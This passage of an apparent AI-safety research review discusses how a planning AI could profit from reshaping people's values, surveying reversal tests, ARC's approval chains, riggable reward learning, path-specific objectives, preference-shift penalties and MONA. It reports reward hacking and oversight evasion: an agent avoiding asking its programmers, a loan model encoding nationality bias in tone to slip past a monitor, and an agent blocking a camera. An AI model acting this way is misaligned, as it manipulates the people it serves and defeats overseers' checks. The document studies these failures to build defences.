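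Researchers could add towns that get both changes at once, to test whether spacing them out matters, and towns that get neither, as a baseline. They would also need the later follow-up to distinguish a lasting effect of order from a temporary preference for whatever was newest.

The starting population would volunteer for both changes, since they score the pair at 1.0, but five years in they would want to refuse the second. Researchers would normally let participants withdraw, so the towns might end up with different changes. If X-first and Y-first towns both mostly refused their second change, that would be strong evidence that order had affected their choices. But researchers could no longer compare how the two groups judged the same society.

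The number of towns matters more than the number of residents, because the researchers assign the order to whole towns. With three towns in each group, there are only 20 ways to divide them. If order had no effect, chance would still produce the most extreme split in the predicted direction one time in 20, however many people lived in the towns. With ten towns in each group, there are 184,756 ways to divide them, so a clear result would be much harder to attribute to chance.

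Contact between towns would be another problem. People move, follow the same news and have friends elsewhere, so an X-first town might get used to anonymity before it adopted Y. This would probably make the groups more alike and hide some of the effect. A town also can't show what happens when a whole country adopts a change. People who dislike sharing their moods can leave one town, but they may have nowhere to go if everyone has the device.

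The most important stages would be the hardest to test. A town that ended most paid work might be unable to restore it if the trial went badly, and it would take decades to see the effects of fifty extra years of life. Researchers could test a few important pairs of changes, but not every possible order of ten changes.

A trial can show that order matters without showing which order is better. A planner would also learn from it which order wins the most approval, so a society would need to decide in advance what to do with the results. For example, it could agree that if the order of two changes affected people's values, the planner could no longer choose that order on its own.

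### Would the other order have seemed worse?

After such a trial, each group may prefer the order it lived through. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a similar pattern among Californian electricity customers who were asked to choose between combinations of price and reliability. In a group with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3% chose to keep their service, and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

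Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this kind of bias. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase something, such as human intelligence, we ask whether it would be good to reduce it. If they think that would also be bad, they need to explain why the current level is better than one slightly higher or lower. If they can't, they may be favouring the current level only because it already exists.

To apply the test to order, if people who lived through A then B think the reverse would have been worse, we ask people who lived through B then A what they think of A then B. If each group prefers its own order, both need to explain why. In the privacy example, people used to X and people used to Y each prefer their own society by 4.4 points, and neither group can justify this without appealing to values it acquired along the way, so their approval is weak evidence that one order was better.

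Some groups could pass this test. People who introduced public incomes before ending paid work could say that the reverse order would have left millions without money, and those who had lived through the change might well accept that reason. Bostrom and Ord likewise allow that transition costs or risks can sometimes justify keeping things as they are.

The original test assumes that if something can take many possible values, the current one is unlikely to be the best. This assumption is weaker when there are only two possible orders, because a person could easily have lived through the better one, than when there are thousands. Even with thousands, preferring one's own order needn't be a mistake. Bostrom and Ord note that people who keep a mug they have just been given may have become attached to it, which isn't irrational.

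Bostrom and Ord's second test compares two routes to the same result. Suppose a poison in the water would make everyone slightly less intelligent, and people take a permanent treatment that cancels the damage. Years later, the poison disappears, which would leave them more intelligent than they were originally. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this, and conclude that there is a strong case for taking the treatment even if there had never been a poison.

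For a staged transformation, the equivalent test would be whether people who reached the same society by different routes would all keep it. If they would, their approval probably doesn't depend on the route. X and Y together only partly pass this test. Everyone prefers having both to having neither, but people used to X would like to drop Y, and people used to Y would like to drop X.

Bostrom and Ord consider that people in the poison story might accept the result because they have got used to the treatment, but doubt that this would matter much. This effect could be decisive for a planner, as the change of opinion in Gothenburg suggests.

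Bostrom and Ord repeat the poison story many times in a footnote. People approve each treatment and end up far more intelligent than anyone today. Bostrom and Ord challenge opponents to say when someone should have stopped, much as the AI in the joke about value changes asked for the first forbidden transition. They see the chain as support for its result, but a planner could build a similar chain that leads to a much worse one.

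### Leaving the decision to wiser people later

ARC's report relies on people approving changes gradually. It is mainly about how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, for example that a thief has taken a diamond while the security cameras still show it in place. ARC concentrates on questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is there or whether people are alive and healthy. It hopes people can work out for themselves whether a distant future is good if AI systems "keep us safe and give us space to grow up and become wiser", and it doesn't expect the system to tell them.

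One of the report's appendices sketches how this could guide an AI system:

1. A person considers possible versions of themselves about a day from now, and asks the AI system simple questions about each, such as whether they had enough to eat.
2. They choose the version they would most trust to make the next choice. They can also choose somebody else, or a machine.
3. That person chooses the next in the same way, and the process continues for a long time.
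4. The AI system takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

This resembles stage-by-stage approval with one-day stages, except that the AI system predicts most of the choices. If living with X lowered the weight a person puts on privacy from 0.5 to 0.3 over ten years, the average change would be about 0.00005 a day. Someone comparing possible versions of themselves tomorrow would notice a missed meal but not such a small change in their values.

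ARC accepts that small errors could add up and send the process off course, but replies that people already face this risk because their daily choices help determine who they become. That is true, but in ordinary life no single planner arranges all of a person's days.

To defend against subtle manipulation, ARC's report therefore proposes judging an outcome by averaging over all the futures that looked equally good in advance, so that one unusual future has little influence. Suppose someone watches a ten-second advert designed by a brilliant marketer, and five years later devotes their life to making paperclips. They can't tell that anything went wrong. But beforehand, they would have been equally happy to watch many other adverts, and after almost any of those they would have thought paperclips a poor use of a life.

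In the privacy example, we could average the judgements of the people produced by all six orders. Three orders produce people with a weight of 0.3 and three produce people with a weight of 0.7, so X and Z together score −1.0 on average, and the best outcome is X and Y together. But if we count only the four orders whose outcomes the starting population would accept, the average weight is 0.6 and Y alone scores highest, at 1.6. Whoever decides which orders to count can therefore change which outcome scores highest.

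Averaging can also discard good influences. ARC imagines that people can think clearly for long periods only in a particular mixture of air, and slowly go mad in most others. Averaging over all the mixtures would treat sanity as an outlier. Similarly, if introducing machine advisers first were the only order that helped people think better, averaging over every order would give that order little weight. ARC therefore favours conditions close to those people are adapted to. It suggests shielding people from some changes, or slowing those changes through agreements between AI systems.

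The report also proposes having people from one possible future judge another instead of their own. A planner then gains nothing by making people easy to please, because they don't rate the future they live in. People used to Y, for instance, would score X and Z at −7.4. But the order of changes shaped those judges too, and ARC acknowledges that their preferences may differ from those of everyone in the world they are judging.

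Commenting on ARC's announcement of the report, Wei Dai asked why this defence wouldn't also filter out a friend's good argument for changing your values. ARC replied that it would, because it filters out anything that significantly changes people's values unless they specifically want it. People who can't tell help from manipulation could reflect separately until they are wiser, talk only to those they trust, or commit early to avoiding powerful AI advisers. A society that followed this advice would give up much of what it might learn from a staged transformation.

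The same exchange raised a problem with rival planners. If two AI systems both push someone in the same direction, changing what one of them does may make no difference, because the other will succeed anyway. The average would then show no sign of manipulation. ARC proposed varying the decisions of all the systems at once, but was unsure whether this was realistic. Dai also doubted that an AI system could predict the opinions of people in very unlikely futures. The reply was that the people in the chain should closely resemble those who will actually exist.

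ARC didn't claim to have solved its main problem and described the scheme for choosing successors as a rough illustration. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a related difficulty in handing decisions to AI systems in steps. The first systems that people trust would have to help make later handovers go well, but people couldn't effectively check that work. A society that asked its planner to design the approval procedure would have the same difficulty.

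## Can the planner be built so that it gains nothing from changing people's values?

A good approval procedure makes it harder for a planner to gain from choosing the order of changes. But a planner that scores higher when people's values shift still has a reason to look for gaps in the procedure. Several researchers have tried to remove that reason by changing a system's objective or its training. They tested their ideas on simulated people, tiny grids and short tasks for language models, so none of the experiments below measured effects on real people's values.

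### Learning what people want without biasing the answer

A planner would have to keep learning what people want while acting for them, and its actions could affect what it learned. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that assigns equal probability to two possibilities, that its proper goal is to bake cakes and that it is to cause deaths. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmers which goal is right, and it predicts they would say cake.

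If the agent asks, it will value only cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will keep giving each goal half the weight and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 by causing three deaths, so it doesn't ask. Armstrong calls this *motivated value selection*, because the agent's current values influence which values it will come to have. A cleverer agent could also choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, or pick the version of the trolley problem that gets the answer it wants.

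Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics. For every possible goal *u* and every action *a*,

expected probability that *u* is correct, after taking *a* = probability that *u* is correct now.

An agent that follows this rule and predicts that the answer will be "cake" must already be certain of cake, so it gains nothing by keeping quiet. Armstrong shows that the rule must also hold given any other fact the agent might learn, and admits that it isn't clear how to build such an agent.

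*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 points, and success as a doctor 1. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child can choose a goal by choosing which parent to ask. This learning process is *riggable*, because the learner's actions can change which goal it should expect to end up with. If the parents always agree, asking only reveals a fact that the child can't change, and the process is *uninfluenceable*.

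A planner can gain from changing a goal even if the expected goal stays the same. Suppose a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent can secretly swap which side's victory earns the reward. After the swap, white and black are still equally likely to be the side whose victory earns the reward, but the agent now earns it by losing, which is much easier than winning.

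A planner that learns people's values from the latest poll can influence which values it has to satisfy, much as the child with two disagreeing parents can choose which one to ask. In the privacy example, people will give privacy a weight of 0.3 if the planner offers the mood device (X) first, and 0.7 if it offers anonymity (Y) first. The planner will choose the order that leads to the values it can satisfy more easily.

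Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any such process uninfluenceable. Suppose we tell an agent to pursue whatever goal will be in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write the goal itself. If we instead tell it to pursue the goal that *would* have been in the envelope had we never switched it on, it gains nothing by writing its own.

They tested this on a grid of twelve squares containing two parents, some money and a stethoscope. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and every move costs 0.1. The standard agent adopts the goal named by the first parent it visits. The counterfactual agent pursues the goal it would have learned by going straight to the mother. The researchers defined the mother's answer as correct, which gives these scores:

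| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent wastes moves visiting the mother to hear an answer it could already predict. In the second, it avoids both parents and takes the money, because not asking leaves it half committed to banking.

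A counterfactual planner would serve the values people would have had without it. In the privacy example that means a weight of 0.5, so it would never propose the thought-reading device (Z). But by year thirty people might actually hold different values, which the planner would ignore. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Stage-by-stage approval is meant to let people correct the plan as they go. To make the planner's goal uninfluenceable, they would have to decide in advance how much their later opinions could change it.

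Armstrong also proposed an agent that does change its goal when people tell it to, but is indifferent to whether they do. When it switches from goal *u* to goal *v*, its objective becomes

*v* − (expected *v* after switching) + (expected *u* if it had not switched).

Suppose the planner begins by serving the starting population and switches to the new values after the first stage. If X comes first, it can expect 5.4 under the new values, compared with 0.5 if it had kept the old goal, so the adjustment subtracts 5.4 and adds 0.5. If Y comes first, the adjustment subtracts 2.7 and adds 0.5. The expected total is 0.5 either way, so the planner has no reason to favour the order that leads to Z.

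Armstrong proves that such an agent gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the switch, but he didn't test one. A drawback of the design is that, before the switch, the agent would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain under its current goal. A planner serving today's voters might use up a forest their children would have loved, even if the voters gained almost nothing. The planner might also have no reason to maintain the machinery that updates its goal, or to include it in the agents it creates to carry out the plan.

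### Ignoring benefits that come through changes in people

Another approach lets a system model how its actions change people but gives it no credit for the benefits of those changes. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) first divides the world into a *delicate* part and a robust part. The delicate part is hard to write a goal for and easy to damage on purpose, as people's political beliefs may be.

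They then draw a causal diagram, in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. For a planner, the relevant chains would be:

- stage → condition of society → reward
- stage → people's values → reward
- stage → condition of society → people's later values → reward

A system can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. The second and third chains give the planner an incentive to control people's values. A *path-specific objective* removes the arrows leading into those values. Developers score a plan using the values people would have had under some default action, instead of the values the plan would produce. The planner can then earn credit only through the first chain.

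Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot fetching an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 point. The short path is worth 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. A robot with a path-specific objective scores each plan as if the person will stay where they are, so pushing doesn't raise the score and the robot takes the long path. But if the person has already fallen in, it takes the short path. When the researchers made the robot move at random 10% of the time, it sometimes knocked the person in by accident and then took the short path.

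A planner could take advantage of changed values in the same way. Suppose it scores each plan using the weight people currently give privacy. At the start, it has no reason to offer X as a step toward Z, but it may offer X on its own merits. Once people are used to X, the planner recalculates using the new weight they give privacy and proposes Z, so society ends up with both devices even though the planner never aimed for that.

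The researchers also tried path-specific objectives in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built, treating readers' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the service as robust. Interests drifted more slowly than under the ordinary objective, and recommendations were nearly as accurate. Some drift remained because the simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat, and accurate ones did so faster because they showed readers the same topics repeatedly.

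Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their method is safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They give the example of a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already withstand pressure from many directions. That is plausible for a news feed, but much less so for a society that has just ended paid work.

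Beyond a single step, developers can't identify from experiments alone how much of a plan's benefit came through the delicate part, so they need a simulator or further assumptions. Somebody must also decide what counts as delicate, which the researchers call a complicated ethical decision. If people's beliefs count as delicate, a planner would assign no value to machine advisers that help people think better, because all of the advisers' benefit comes through changes in people.

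### Penalising changes in values

A path-specific objective removes a planner's incentive to change people's values, but doesn't give it an incentive to avoid changing them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) instead proposes penalizing a system for shifting people's preferences away from a baseline, whether or not the shift is a side effect.

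They first train a model on users' past choices to predict how a new recommender would change their preferences. They then train the recommender on a total with three parts:

- how much users engage with its recommendations, given the preferences they have at the time
- how much they would engage with the same items if they still had their initial preferences
- how much they would engage with them if they had the preferences that random recommendations would have produced, which stand in for "natural" change

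The researchers simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle. At two places on the circle, users chose more predictably, so a recommender could win more engagement by moving people there. They compared recommenders trained for immediate engagement with others trained for long-term engagement:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences | Total |
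|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Immediate, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement by gathering users in one part of the circle, where they liked things their earlier selves would not have. The immediate recommender pushed them the same way, but less. With the penalty, the long-term recommender kept users close to both baselines. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight.

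Those figures assume perfect knowledge of how users change. The penalty still worked when the researchers used their learned model instead. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but underestimated the harm, giving an unpenalised long-term recommender a total of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. It had learned from 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each, and a planner would have no comparable data.

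The planner's choice would also depend on the strength of the penalty. In the privacy example, the initial and no-action baselines are the same, so counting both would give the starting population two-thirds of the weight in Pettigrew's average. The planner would then choose X alone or Y alone. If only one baseline were counted, that population would get half the weight, and the planner would choose X and Z.

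*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits instead of a penalty. One limit caps how far a system may move people's preferences in a single step, and another caps the total over a longer period, both measured against a baseline policy. A planner then couldn't make a large change in values even if it would gain a lot of approval. But the size of a shift doesn't reliably predict its consequences. In the privacy example, moving the weight from 0.50 to 0.42 is enough to make people refuse Y and accept Z. A cap of 0.1 would allow that shift but forbid larger ones that might not affect any vote.

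Penalties and caps suit a recommender better than a planner, because a recommender can do its job without changing people much. A penalty strong enough to keep a society's values near the baseline might rule out every order that includes ending paid work. A weaker one would steer the planner towards orders that change values less, which may be all anyone could ask of it. But it would penalise the change in Swiss attitudes to women's suffrage in the same way as a change produced by propaganda.

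### Rewarding foresight instead of results

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses the incentive by limiting how far ahead a system learns to plan. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that lead to high rewards, including rewards many steps later. This can teach it *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an early action sets up a later reward in a way the developers wouldn't want. One example is putting X first so that people will approve Z.

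MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The system learns only from the reward for its current step:

reward for this step = immediate result + overseer's approval.

The overseer judges each step by how useful they expect it to be later, so the system can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that the system has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step.

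They compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks. The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had only two steps each.

| Task | The cheat | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write ten tests for a program, then write the program | Write tests that are correct but too easy | High measured score, poor results on hidden tests | Lower measured score, better results on hidden tests |
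| Remove nationality from a loan application, then decide on the loan | Hide the nationality in the wording | Scores above the limit for honest decisions | Scores close to that limit |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera and push in two boxes | Blocks the camera | Pushes in one box |

The researchers set up the loan task so that the right answer always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinary system learned to describe the same finances in a different tone depending on the applicant's nationality. For a Welsh teacher earning $61,468 and spending $61,113, it wrote approvingly of a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", it warned that the applicant had very little disposable income. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. Officials who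 plan to inspect a planner's written reasons could miss a similar bias.

The researchers then changed how they calculated approval in the loan task. They let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and based approval on the copy's decision. The cheating came back, even though the system was still learning from one step at a time. They concluded that approval must depend on whether a step looks good in advance, not on what happens afterwards.

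This condition is hard for a planner to meet. Officials could still train the planner on each vote as it happened, and people could still use what they had learned from stage one when they voted on stage two. But the planner could not be given credit for stage one on the grounds that people later came to like it. An open agency would break this condition if its managers kept the planning models whose past plans had become most popular. A prediction market on later approval would also break it, since traders would work out that X makes people fond of Z and bet on sequences that begin with X.

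Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 to show overseers a simulated outcome before they rate an action, so that systems gain less from telling people what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues reply that this risks bringing back multi-step cheating. MONA can't prevent flattery, but they would rather find other ways to stop it. A simulation of the plan's thirtieth year could alert overseers to a famine they hadn't foreseen, but it could also show them a contented population whose values the plan had changed.

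Without results to learn from, the planner can only make plans as good as the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA would find the best possible plan if approval reflected the true long-term value of every step. With an expert overseer, it does at least as well as the expert, but nobody is an expert in transforming a society. MONA would also miss good plans that people can't yet understand. The researchers' example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably have marked it down.

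Developers are also supposed to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge. Ending most paid work is one stage in the plan, but its effects would last for decades. Monthly steps would be easier to judge, but the overseers' values might shift a little every month. After living with X, they would give privacy a weight of 0.3 and sincerely approve Z. MONA removes the planner's reason to arrange this shift, but it could still happen.

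Farquhar and colleagues say the method can't guarantee that a system won't cheat over several steps, because a system might do so by luck or from habits it learned elsewhere in training. They also advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring would be enough.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeated the box-pushing experiment and tried approval from a learned model. Its agents had less training than those in the original experiment and performed too weakly to show whether the method works with learned approval. More training might make them competent, or it might bring the cheating back. The paper suggests using MONA for content recommendation, but says the main difficulty is building approval that reflects "genuine user value" rather than engagement. For a planner, overseers would have to judge whether a stage was good for people,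 rather than whether people would come to like it, before anyone had lived through it.
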